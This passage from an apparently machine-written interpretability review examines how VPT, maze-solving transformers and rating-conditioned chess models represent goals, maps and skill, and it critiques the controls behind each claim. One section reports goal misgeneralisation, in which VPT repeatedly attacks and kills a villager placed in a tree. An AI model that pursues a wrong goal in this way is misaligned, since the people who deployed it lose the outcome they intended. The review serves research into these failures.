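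A complementary test would be to corrupt the run by replacing VPT's recent frames with frames from another episode, then restore only head 0.9's original output. By Heimersheim and Nanda's reasoning, this should recover the behaviour if the heads are redundant. If it recovers nothing and ablating the heads together does no special damage, head 0.9 is probably irrelevant to the behaviour on those inputs. A failed restoration alone would be weaker evidence, because the head might depend on another component that is still corrupted.

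### Six seconds of memory

VPT takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds, far longer than its memory lasts. To see how it keeps track of the task, Jucys and colleagues plotted the largest attention weight that any of its 64 heads gave to each frame in memory. The last three or four frames always stood out, along with a few older "key-frames". Some showed a block that the agent had just destroyed, and another showed the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues speculate that key-frames help VPT recognise which stage it has reached. Because the plot shows only the largest weight, a frame can look important even if only one head attends to it.

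Their interventions on the memory and the frames give firmer evidence about narrower claims.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory before every step | VPT barely reaches a tree, chops one log and never crafts anything |
| Show the inventory screen for one frame | Head 0.1 attends mainly to that frame for most of the time it stays in memory |
| Replace 128 frames with plain red | The attack probability recovers within a few frames, while camera movements take much longer |
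| Repeat the opening frame 1,000 times | Head 1.2 still attends to every fourth frame |

Erasing VPT's memory shows that the agent needs it, but this removes the most recent frames along with the key-frames. Another experiment suggests that key-frames are not always necessary. Jucys and colleagues started VPT with enough logs for a crafting table, so its memory contained no tree-chopping. In one early trial, it dropped the logs and went looking for trees. This happened again only after more than 500 further episodes, in most of which VPT used the logs and continued the task. At this stage, then, the current screen usually contains enough information for the agent to continue. Blocking attention to the key-frames but not to the last four frames would show whether VPT needs them at later stages.

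The repeated-frame experiment is also a reason not to read too much into attention. Because the frames are all identical, head 1.2 cannot be selecting them for their contents. The arm's attack animation repeats every four frames, so the head may have learned that interval in training.

The single inventory frame still changed action probabilities by about 0.1 per cent after it had left the 128-frame window. Information can outlast the window because the stored activations for one frame contain information from earlier frames. The effect is too small to suggest that VPT remembers the whole task this way.

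### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might recognise trees by unreliable cues. They first put villagers under leaves in a village. VPT sometimes attacked the villagers, but they ran off and it stopped. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes and enclosed him with invisible barriers. VPT usually attacked this "villager-tree", and in roughly 30 per cent of episodes it landed the 20 or so punches needed to kill him.

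They describe this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The experiment shows that VPT attacks the villager in this arrangement. We can only infer that it mistakes him for a trunk, though other behaviour supports this. In one recording, VPT punched him for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. In another, it checked its inventory after attacking him, as it normally does after attacking a tree. A related agent called STEVE-1, which builds on VPT and takes written instructions, spent several minutes destroying a house when told to chop trees.

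The internal evidence about why VPT attacks the villager is weaker. Maps of which pixels most affect the output suggest that, from a distance, VPT responds more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk, and a visualisation of one convolutional layer shows no clear boundary between villager and tree. Neither shows which features trigger the attack. Changing the villager's clothes and removing the leaves, separately and together, would be more informative.

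Jucys and colleagues intervened on the network with a steering vector. They took the first transformer layer's MLP activations for an image of a tree, subtracted those for an empty field, and added three times the difference while VPT played. VPT kept punching the air. When they reversed the sign, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. The direction influences attacking, but the two images differ in many ways, so it need not represent "tree". Adding the vector also left VPT unable to complete tasks. To connect the steering result to the mistake, one could measure how far a villager-tree moves the activations along this direction and test whether removing that shift stops the attack.

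In a preliminary trial, VPT could attack only when its attack probability exceeded 99 per cent. It left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, then got stuck trying to dig through grass. Its attack probability was apparently lower for the villager than for the tree, at least before it started punching, so it may not treat the two as the same.

### From symbolic grids to pixels

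MemoryDT's encoding gave every object in every cell its own vector, so Bloom and Bailey could find the instruction feature in the input and predict which decoys would reproduce it. VPT's image encoder mixes the objects in a frame into one vector before attention, so attention maps can show which frame a head attends to but not which object in it matters. If the confusion between villager and tree arises in the encoder, ablating attention heads will not reveal its source.

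Networks that work from pixels can still form simple representations. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the positions of objects, and shifting the networks' activations along the probes' directions changed their predictions correspondingly. These networks predict what the game will do rather than choose actions, but researchers could apply the same method to VPT. Its Minecraft environment provides the inventory contents, which VPT never receives directly, so they could train a probe for the number of logs and then test whether changing that representation makes the agent start crafting.

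Recent work on other game agents gives little reason to expect each attention head to have one clear function. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines an agent for a strategy game in which players search for an enemy general. Most of its 56 heads had no clean interpretation, and many seemed to change function after events such as first contact with the enemy. One head's attention narrowed during the game until it settled on the general's location, though this was also the head with the highest score for attention to that location. *3A-VLA* (2026) reports that extra training on abstract descriptions of the scene concentrated the attention of an agent tested in Minecraft. Both findings come from attention maps, which don't show whether the heads affect the agents' actions.

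Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat, because retraining VPT from different random weights might change both its mechanisms and its response to the villager. Repeating the analysis across several agents would require methods that need less compute. One candidate is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching without running every patch. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) checked these estimates in two robot-control models. The estimates closely matched real patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in $\pi_{0.5}$, where they were least reliable in the early layers. Head 0.9 is in VPT's first transformer layer, so an estimate of its influence would need to be checked against real patching.

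## Maze-solving transformers: how a route is represented and chosen

Maze-solving transformers avoid two obstacles to interpreting VPT, which never receives its goal as an input and whose image encoder blends everything on the screen into one vector. Their prompt lists which cells of a grid are connected and gives the start and goal, and the network writes the shortest route one cell at a time. They are behavioural cloning agents with no requested return. Researchers have found that these networks build an internal map of the maze and that editing it can change the route. How the networks choose a route on that map is still unknown.

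### A maze written as text

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave each grid cell its own token. A connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The connections come in random order, followed by the start, the goal and a marker that opens the path. Most of the mazes have no loops, so they have only one route from start to goal that doesn't double back.

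In an invented 3 by 3 maze, with cells written as (row, column) and counted from 0 at the top left, the start is (1,0) and the goal is (1,2). One corridor goes up from the start and along the top row to (0,2), and another goes down and along the bottom row to (2,2). The centre cell is a dead end off the top row. If the goal connects to (0,2), the correct first move is up, and if it connects to (2,2), it is down. Everything near the start is the same in both cases, and both moves leave the agent at the same straight-line distance from the goal. The correct first move therefore depends on a single connection at the far end of the route, and that connection could be anywhere in the list.

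A route is easier to find by working backwards from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why this is true for trees. Each node has one parent but may have several children, so going up from the goal never involves a choice, whereas going down from the root does. A network therefore has to find the upward path first.

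### A map that probes can read

Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two networks. "Hallway" has about 1.2 million parameters and was trained on mazes without forks. "Jirpy" has about 9.6 million parameters and was trained on mazes with forks, in which the densely connected part was at most 6 by 6. The table gives jirpy's results on 256 new mazes of each size.

| Jirpy's route | 6 by 6 mazes | 7 by 7 mazes |
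|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 82.4% | 29.3% |
| Crosses no wall | 84.0% | 29.7% |
| Ends at the goal | 99.2% | 98.4% |

In the larger mazes, jirpy's paths almost always ended at the goal, but about 70 per cent of them went through a wall. The model had learned to end paths with the goal token more robustly than it had learned to avoid walls, so reaching the goal is poor evidence that it found a valid route.

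To test whether the network represents the maze internally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the token that marks the start of the path. At that point the network has processed the whole maze but has not produced any of the route. Each probe predicted whether one side of one cell had a wall. The probes worked best at layer 2, where their average accuracy was above 90 per cent, although the outer walls, which are always present, raise that figure. Most of the maze was therefore linearly decodable from a single token position.

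Hallway formed no clear map of this kind. It could follow a corridor without one, and it had an attention head that read mainly from cells connected to the current one, which would be enough to find the next step. Jirpy's map became readable during the periods of training when its performance improved most. But this evidence is correlational, and some networks in a wider set of training runs solved mazes well without any map that the probes could read. According to the follow-up study, attempts to change a route by editing along probe directions had also failed.

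### How connections gather on the semicolons

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examined two networks, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. "Stan" has a learned vector for every position in the sequence and solved 96.6 per cent of its test mazes. "Terry" uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and solved 94.3 per cent.

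In both networks, first-layer heads gather information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. They read from the connection's two cells, which are one and three tokens before the semicolon. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do this, as do three of Stan's eight.

Stan's heads also read from different cells. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one head reads mostly from cells of one colour and the other two mostly from cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the heads read both ends of a connection. After the hundredth token, the heads switch to reading the tokens five and seven positions back, which are the cells of the previous connection.

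Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after the first layer. To find candidate features for each connection, they trained a decision tree to predict from the SAE features at a semicolon whether that semicolon followed the connection, and took the features the tree relied on. Comparing mazes with and without the connection did not reliably isolate its feature, because changing a connection can also change the route and the features that represent it.

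Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general. Spies and colleagues speculate that Stan had not fully separated its map from information about position. This might explain why earlier attempts to steer with a probe failed, since a single probe direction would also alter the general feature. But the probes in the 2023 study read the path marker rather than the semicolons, so steering may instead have failed because later layers take connections from the semicolons and make little use of the copy at the path marker.

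### Checking the heads against the features

The attention patterns and the SAE features came from separate analyses, so Spies and colleagues could test one against the other. The first test combined the heads' weights with their measured attention. If a semicolon follows a connection between cells $c$ and $c'$, the heads should write

$$\sum_h W_{OV}^h\,(a_c^h\, t_c + a_{c'}^h\, t_{c'})$$

where $t_c$ is the embedding of cell $c$, $a_c^h$ is the attention that head $h$ gives it, averaged over 100 examples, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the head's OV matrix. For Stan, this vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the SAE's feature for the connection, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general semicolon feature. They chose that coefficient to maximise the match, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. It is still a single number shared by all the connections.

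In a second, causal test, they replaced one head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, then measured how much the SAE features changed. Stan's features responded to the heads identified from the attention patterns, with the same chessboard division. Terry's features also responded, but with no clear pattern linking heads to connections. Terry's features are thus cleaner than Stan's but harder to trace to individual heads.

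### Adding and removing a connection

Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed for it, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples per connection and counted an example as a success when the network acted as though the maze had changed.

Adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases for Stan, and removing one never worked. The removal result is weak evidence about Stan's map, because a removal test has to start from a maze with an extra connection, which made the list longer than any in Stan's training. Stan has no trained vectors for the additional positions, so it already failed on the unedited maze. Terry's position encoding handles longer lists better, and additions still worked more often than removals, so the evidence for a real asymmetry comes from Terry.

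In a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The difference could also come from how the edits were made. An addition writes the same connection at every semicolon, perhaps 35 times, while a removal deletes it from only one. After a removal, the tokens for the two cells are also still next to each other in the prompt, where later heads could attend to them. Adding the feature at only one semicolon would test the first possibility, and blocking attention to the two cell tokens after a removal would test the second.

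The researchers could activate more connections inside Stan than any training maze contained, and it sometimes still produced the right route. When they gave it a prompt with that many connections, it failed. The number of connections was therefore not the obstacle. A longer prompt also adds positions, which the internal edit does not, and this points to position encoding as the cause.

The additions are also a hard test of route choice, because the training mazes never required the network to choose between two routes. In a maze without loops, a new connection can change the shortest route only by creating a loop. The old route remains open, so the network has to choose the shorter of the two. A success rate of 35 per cent shows that the features affect the route, but a network that ran a reliable shortest-path search on its map should do better, unless the edit disrupts the search.

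### Learning a grid from walks

Stan and Terry receive their maps as lists. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network forms a map when it sees only walks through a grid. They trained versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on open 4 by 4 grids whose cells had random two-letter names. A walk alternates names with directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change from grid to grid, so the network has to work out each layout from the walk.

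The "foraging" model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second model received a walk that visited every cell exactly once and learned to output a shortest path between two given cells. A third model started from the second's weights and trained further on shortest paths, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as context.

| Test | Foraging | Shortest path, full walks | Shortest path, random walks |
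|---|---|---|---|
| Usual task | 98.3% | 100% | over 97% |
| 5 by 5 grids | 98.3% | 3.6% on straight edge-to-edge paths | 78% on those paths, 42.2% overall |
| Coordinates in the activations | clear map | mirror-image cells nearly identical | noisy grid, later lost |

The foraging scores are for predicting a valid next step, which is much easier than writing a whole shortest path, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the models. The second model also scored zero on walks of lengths not seen in training. Since GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, this failure may partly have the same cause as Stan's.

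Linear probes recovered a cell's coordinates from the foraging model's activations, with $R^2$ rising from 0.15 in layer 1 to 0.93 in layer 8. The directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. To find the layer at which this map was sufficient to complete a loop, Baumgartner and colleagues gave the model sequences such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the right answer is "aa". They zeroed the activations of all the direction tokens except the last, at the input to one layer at a time.

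For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when this intervention was applied in early layers and 100 per cent from layer 8 onwards. By then the model had moved the necessary information from the direction tokens to other positions. For a simple step out and back, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attend to the second-last cell, which is the answer after a reversal, so the model had a shortcut for this case in addition to its map.

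Another experiment isolated a single position update. The researchers copied layer 1's attention output at a direction token from one walk into another, where the agent was in a different cell and moving in a different direction. In 97.4 per cent of 1,000 trials (the paper also gives the number as 100, which could not yield that percentage), the model output the cell reached by taking the copied direction from the second walk's position. In 2.2 per cent, it output the destination from the first walk. The copied activation therefore mostly represented a direction, such as south, rather than a particular destination.

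The shortest-path models recovered gradually in the direction-token experiment and depended on those tokens through all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recomputing position from the path so far, and that training on exploratory data tends to produce maps, while goal-directed data tends to produce bounded shortcuts. One weakness of the comparison is that the foraging model had to name one cell while the others had to write a path. Writing a path may require the directions again at each step, even in a network that has a map. Giving all three models the same question would remove this problem.

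The conclusion also doesn't extend to mazes in general. Jirpy formed a readable map even though its training loss covered only the path tokens, so that it learned purely from goal-directed examples. Its prompt gave the connections explicitly, and it could not have worked out where the walls were from a shortcut based on a regular grid.

### What would count as search

Here, a network counts as searching if it works through intermediate cells between the goal and the current position and uses the result to choose a move. None of the maze or grid studies shows a network doing this. In Baumgartner and colleagues' open grids, search is unnecessary because any move that reduces the difference in coordinates lies on a shortest path. In mazes with walls, such a move can lead off the shortest path, but a network could still choose moves by some other rule that doesn't require search.

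*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives convincing evidence of how a six-layer network finds paths in trees of 16 nodes, which it did with 99.7 per cent accuracy. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it and copies the goal to the final position. Each later layer looks up the parent of the latest node found and adds it to the path, so the network climbs one level of the tree per layer, up to five levels.

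Exchanging a head's output between different trees tested what information that output carried. If the output of the head in layer 4 carries only the identity of the node three levels above the goal, then the output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. With such replacements, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, its search combined partial routes stored at other tokens, and it also fell back on a shortcut, favouring child nodes that were not dead ends.

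Mazes are harder than these trees because their connections have no direction. In the 3 by 3 example, a search working back from the goal reaches (0,2) and then (0,1), where it has to follow both (0,0) and the dead end in the centre. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found a method that could handle branching, though the graphs it studied had directed edges. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap, so the sets can double in size with each layer. The analysis found this process in trained networks on almost every input, but not in an untrained network. The networks learned it only from data designed to make shortcuts useless, and learned it less often as graphs grew.

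A maze network's depth doesn't determine which method it uses. Stan has five layers left after the first gathers the connections, so climbing one step per layer would cover only 5 steps, but doubling the distance at each layer could cover 32. Training data may matter more. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer learns an exact algorithm for whether nodes are connected if its training graphs are within its capacity, but learns to rely on how many connections each node has if they exceed it.

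A network can also represent a whole graph and choose good moves without either kind of search. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers on shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes, with nearly the same input format as the mazes. They found no sign of step-by-step search. The first layer places each connection in a space where distances roughly follow distances in the graph. In the second layer, one head reads the connections at the current node and another reads those at the goal. Cohen and colleagues propose that the network takes the connection

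$$\arg\min_{i \in \text{current}}\; \min_{j \in \text{goal}} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$$

where $e_i$ is the position of connection $i$ in that space. In other words, it takes whichever connection looks closest to the goal.

When Cohen and colleagues programmed this rule directly, it scored 99.32 per cent, against 99.42 per cent for the network. The similar scores are limited evidence that the network uses the rule, because any two methods this accurate must both be right on at least 98.7 per cent of the test, however they work. Better evidence is that the rule predicted how wide the network had to be. Graphs with 10 nodes can have 45 connections, and a network of width 64 learned the task while one of width 32 failed. But the researchers did not edit the distances to see whether the path changed.

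Even in much larger models, accuracy does not show how a route was found. GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent of the mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) by listing paths in written text, but models given this task failed when the list became too long. A small maze transformer produces no such text, so researchers have to look for intermediate steps in its activations.

Stan and Terry might search, follow learned distances or use some mixture. These interventions would give different results for each:

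| Intervention | If the network searches | If it follows learned distances | If it heads straight for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the connection at the goal's end of the 3 by 3 maze | first move reverses | first move reverses | first move stays the same |
| Shift a connection closer to the goal in the learned space, without changing the map | no change | route bends towards it | no change |
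| Replace an intermediate cell found on the way back from the goal | later steps of the search follow the new cell | no such cell to replace | no such cell to replace |

The first intervention rules out only the crudest shortcut, because learned distances can reflect the whole maze as well as a search can. The published interventions that added connections were of this type. Sorting them by the distance between the new connection and the first affected move would show whether distant changes work as well as near ones.

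The third is the decisive test, but researchers would first have to locate the intermediate cells. They could train probes at each layer to detect whether the goal is within $k$ steps of a given cell, then check whether the largest readable $k$ grows with depth. A network with learned distances might produce the same probe results, so they would also need to exchange the candidate activations between mazes that agree on one intermediate cell and differ elsewhere, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with trees. This would show whether the network uses those activations as steps in a search.

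## Chess models that play at different skill levels

The maze networks have no input that changes how well they perform, but chess models trained on human games can play at many levels. The user can set the level by entering a player's rating, or the model can estimate the players' strength from the moves so far, which helps it predict the next move. Chess suits this research because Elo ratings measure a player's strength and strong engines can grade every move.

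### Who is playing and what happens

A return-to-go (RTG) describes the rest of the episode, while a rating describes the player. For a rating $k$, the ideal policy is simply how often players with that rating chose each move. Bayes' rule gives it the same form as the return-conditioned policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, k) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(k \mid s, a)}{P(k \mid s)}$$

Here $P(k \mid s, a)$ is the probability that someone who plays move $a$ in position $s$ has rating $k$. It does not depend on how the game ends. In the terms used earlier, conditioning on a rating changes the habit term but does not add a return term. Predicting a move's consequences may still be useful to the network, since strong players choose moves with consequences in mind.

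The difference between conditioning on a result and conditioning on a rating matters when results involve luck. In a hypothetical position, a trap wins within ten moves if the opponent overlooks it, which happens a fifth of the time, and otherwise loses. A careful move never wins that quickly. An ideal policy conditioned on a quick win sets the trap every time. If players rated 2000 set it in 2 per cent of games, a policy conditioned on that rating also sets it 2 per cent of the time, regardless of how often it worked for them. However, no rating can specify that the policy should lose. The two conditions can also overlap, as in MemoryDT's recordings, where a return of 0 usually came from the noisier agent.

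A model that receives no rating can treat skill as a hidden variable. After a history $h$, its best prediction is a mixture:

$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid s, k)$$

Suppose strong players find the best move 80 per cent of the time, weak players find it 40 per cent of the time, and the two groups are equally common. After three best moves in a row, the player is eight times as likely to be strong as weak, and the predicted chance of another best move is 76 per cent. After three misses in a row, that chance is 41 per cent. Training a model only to predict moves therefore rewards it for estimating skill and for playing badly after bad moves.

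### Estimating skill from a transcript

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two GPT-style networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games. The networks received only the written moves, one character at a time, without the board or the rules. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes on its activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Subtracting a piece's probe direction from the activations made the network play largely as though the piece were gone. After such edits, 92 per cent of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit.

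Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network, which did that well because most players in the data had similar ratings. Karvonen then tried the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3 per cent of the time on a randomly initialised copy. This shows that a good deal about skill can be inferred from the transcript before the network has learned anything, and that training accounts for the 21-percentage-point difference. Probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen did not explain.

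To test whether the skill estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games to get a skill vector. Adding a small multiple of this vector at several layers, for every character of the transcript, should make the network play as though the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The networks played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish, rated around 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

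| Network and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a random opening, the vector multiplied the larger network's win rate by 2.6. In normal games it helped only slightly. Karvonen suggests that there was little room to improve because the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the network's own level. Karvonen's blog post on the same work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, puts the best model at about 1500. The small gains may also be overstated, because Karvonen tried several layers and strengths and reported the best results.

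Karvonen made a second vector from the probe's own weights and judged it less successful than the averaged vector in every skill test. However, in the published figures for normal games, subtracting the probe's vector cut the win rates further than subtracting the averaged vector did, to 7.9 and 3.8 per cent.

### Better play or more familiar games?

Random moves can leave either side with a lost position, which should pull the win rate towards 50 per cent. The larger network's win rate fell from 69.6 per cent to 16.7 per cent, so it must have played much worse than usual. Karvonen attributes this to the network treating random moves as evidence of weak players and continuing the game at that level. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 random openings as low-skill, which is consistent with this explanation. But the probe was trained on real games and has only two classes, so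 it would have to assign any unfamiliar activation to one of them.

The alternative explanation is that random openings push the activations away from anything seen in training, and the vector pushes them back. The vector can't simply point toward real games, because both averages come from real games and whatever those games all have in common cancels in the subtraction. The high-skill group is also not the more typical one, since a rating of 1690 is closer to 1550 than to 2050. But weak players' blunders produce disorderly positions, and random openings are very disorderly, so the vector could still contain a direction from disorder to order that has little to do with how well anyone plays.

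Most of the results in the table fit both the skill and the familiarity explanations. A vector that restores familiarity should improve play after random openings, and subtracting it should worsen play in normal games. Only the gains in normal games favour the skill explanation, because those games had no unfamiliar opening to correct, and these gains are the smallest effects. Karvonen found that at least 98 per cent of moves remained legal, which rules out a general collapse but not a loss of familiarity.

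Nor do the tables include a random vector of the same length. That control would address the possibility that any disturbance helps, though it would not separate skill from familiarity. A more useful control would start with a familiarity vector $u$, the average over ordinary games minus the average over random openings, scaled to length 1. Removing it from the skill vector $v$ leaves

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

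If $v'$ still raised the win rate, a return to familiar activations could not fully explain the improvement. A failure to raise it would be harder to interpret, because removing $u$ might also remove some real information about skill.

Natural games avoid that problem. In games between weak players, the text is familiar but the estimated skill is low, so a skill vector should improve the network's moves and a familiarity vector should do little. The opposite should hold for rare but sound openings, where the text is unfamiliar but the estimated skill is high. Karvonen could also compare pairs of transcripts that reach the same position, one through sensible moves and the other through blunders that cancel out.

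A third possibility is that the network loses track of the board. With 99.6 per cent accuracy per square and independent errors, 23 per cent of positions would contain at least one mistake, and random openings might raise that share. Running the board probes on games with random openings would show whether mistakes are more common there, and whether adding the skill vector helps the probes read the board more accurately.

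### Where a rating enters the network

Models that take a rating as an input make some of these comparisons easier, since a researcher can change the rating while keeping the board position fixed. The original Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), needed a separate network for each rating level. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced these with one network that receives only the current position and both players' ratings. This network is a behavioural cloning model of human play, including human mistakes. Like its successor, it also predicts the game's result, which a return-conditioned agent would receive as an input.

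In Maia-2, a convolutional network first turns the board into eight tokens, each a map of some learned feature over the whole board. Two transformer blocks then process them. Maia-2 has 11 rating categories, each with a learned vector, and a linear map turns the two players' vectors into a single vector $r$ that each block adds to its attention queries. Leaving out a scale factor, the score with which token $i$ reads token $j$ becomes

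$$(q_i + r)^\top k_j = q_i^\top k_j + r^\top k_j$$

The rating thus raises the attention scores of some feature maps and lowers those of others, by the same amount for every token that attends to them. If two maps would otherwise get equal attention, adding 1 to the score of one gives it 73 per cent of their combined attention. Within a block, the rating acts only through the QK circuit, whereas an RTG token can also contribute content through the OV circuit, as it may do in Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent.

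Maia-3, the successor that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe, has one token for each of the 64 squares. It represents a rating $k$ by a point on a line between two learned vectors:

$$e_k = \left(1 - \frac{k}{5000}\right) e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}}$$

The network attaches the two players' vectors to every square's description, and a linear map then turns the result into a token. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), which builds on the same design, confirms that all the squares receive the same vector. The straight line resembles the embedding of an RTG, but attention doesn't have to carry the rating between tokens, because each square's token contains it from the start. Even the first MLP layer can therefore combine the rating with the piece on that square.

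*UniMaia* (2026) adds another route, conditioning a chess network on written prompts.

Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's chosen move in up to 22 per cent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 per cent. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted human moves considerably better when it also saw the seven previous positions, even though it already had both ratings. Recent positions must therefore contain information that the ratings lack, perhaps about the player's plan or how well the player is doing in this game. Changing only the rating can thus make it conflict with the history, much as a high RTG can conflict with a slow gait.

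### Does a low rating remove knowledge?

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 at a low rating lacks the knowledge to choose a good move or has it but doesn't use it. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating but always chooses the engine's best move from some higher rating onwards. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

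They then trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as "the opponent has more attackers than I have defenders on e4" or "I can capture the queen". Average accuracy was about 96 per cent after both transformer blocks, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For a typical fact, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained on activations from the highest rating still scored about 93 per cent on activations from the lowest.

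This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it appears, because the convolutional network processes the board before the rating enters, and the transformer blocks add to its output without erasing it. Any fact that is easy to read from that output will probably stay readable at every rating. Probing the tokens before the first transformer block would show how much of the 96 per cent the rating could have affected.

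Tang and colleagues had earlier made this comparison for a few concepts, with less uniform results. Whether the player has two bishops, or can capture the queen, was equally readable at all ratings. But Stockfish's evaluation of the position became more readable as the rating rose, and was less readable after the rating-dependent attention than before. So a low rating may make it harder to read who stands better without affecting the facts about individual pieces. Jiao and colleagues listed only facts that can be computed from the current board without search, and they acknowledge that this leaves out planning several moves ahead.

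They studied the use of knowledge more directly with two interventions. In the first, they retrained only the final linear layer, which turns activations into moves. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move deals with that concept and the low-rated network's move does not. In the second, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on the output of the second block's MLP layer. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it, and multiplied those features' activations while the network chose a move.

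| Intervention | Best move found, rating below 1200 | Best move found, rating 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Amplify random SAE features | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Amplify the concept's SAE features | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Retrain the final layer | 82.8% | 91.2% |

The random features provide a control that Karvonen's experiment lacked, and they show that a general disturbance has almost no effect. Multiplying a feature that is at zero does nothing, so at least some of the concept's features must already have been active at the low rating. Probe accuracy changed by less than one point on average, so the steering did not work by making many more facts readable.

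When Jiao and colleagues retrained the final layer only on activations from the highest rating, it still found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time at low ratings. The original final layer, which is also the same at every rating, finds the best move only 14.4 per cent of the time at the lowest rating. Lowering the rating must therefore shift the activations in directions that strongly affect the original layer but hardly affect the retrained ones.

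Both interventions, though, give the network information about the best move. In every position used to train and test the layer for "my piece on e4 is under threat", the best move deals with that threat. The layer can therefore learn to favour such moves without assessing whether the threat matters more than everything else on the board, which may be just what a weak player is unable to do. Jiao and colleagues found that when the layers were applied to positions selected for other concepts, the layers did worse than the original in all but the lowest rating band. They take this as a sign that the recovery is specific to each concept and not a general gain in strength. The same result would also be expected if each layer relied on the information about the best move.

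A fairer test would train one layer on all the concepts together, including positions where a threat is present but the best move ignores it. The SAE experiment lacks a control that amplifies features for a concept that is on the board but irrelevant to the best move. If the network then responded to the irrelevant threat, that would show that the features control what it responds to, and that the improvement in the table depends on the researchers having picked the right concept.

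There is evidence that, at low ratings, Maia-2 still represents many simple facts that bear on the better move, and that increasing their influence improves its choice. It is unclear whether it can still identify which fact matters. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that unused knowledge is the only mechanism.

### Deeper heads at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for the heads whose influence changes with the rating. The study used the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, which has eight layers of 16 heads. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each head's output in turn and measured the absolute change in one move's logit. If $m_l$ is the total change from the heads in layer $l$, the average depth of their influence is

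$$\frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

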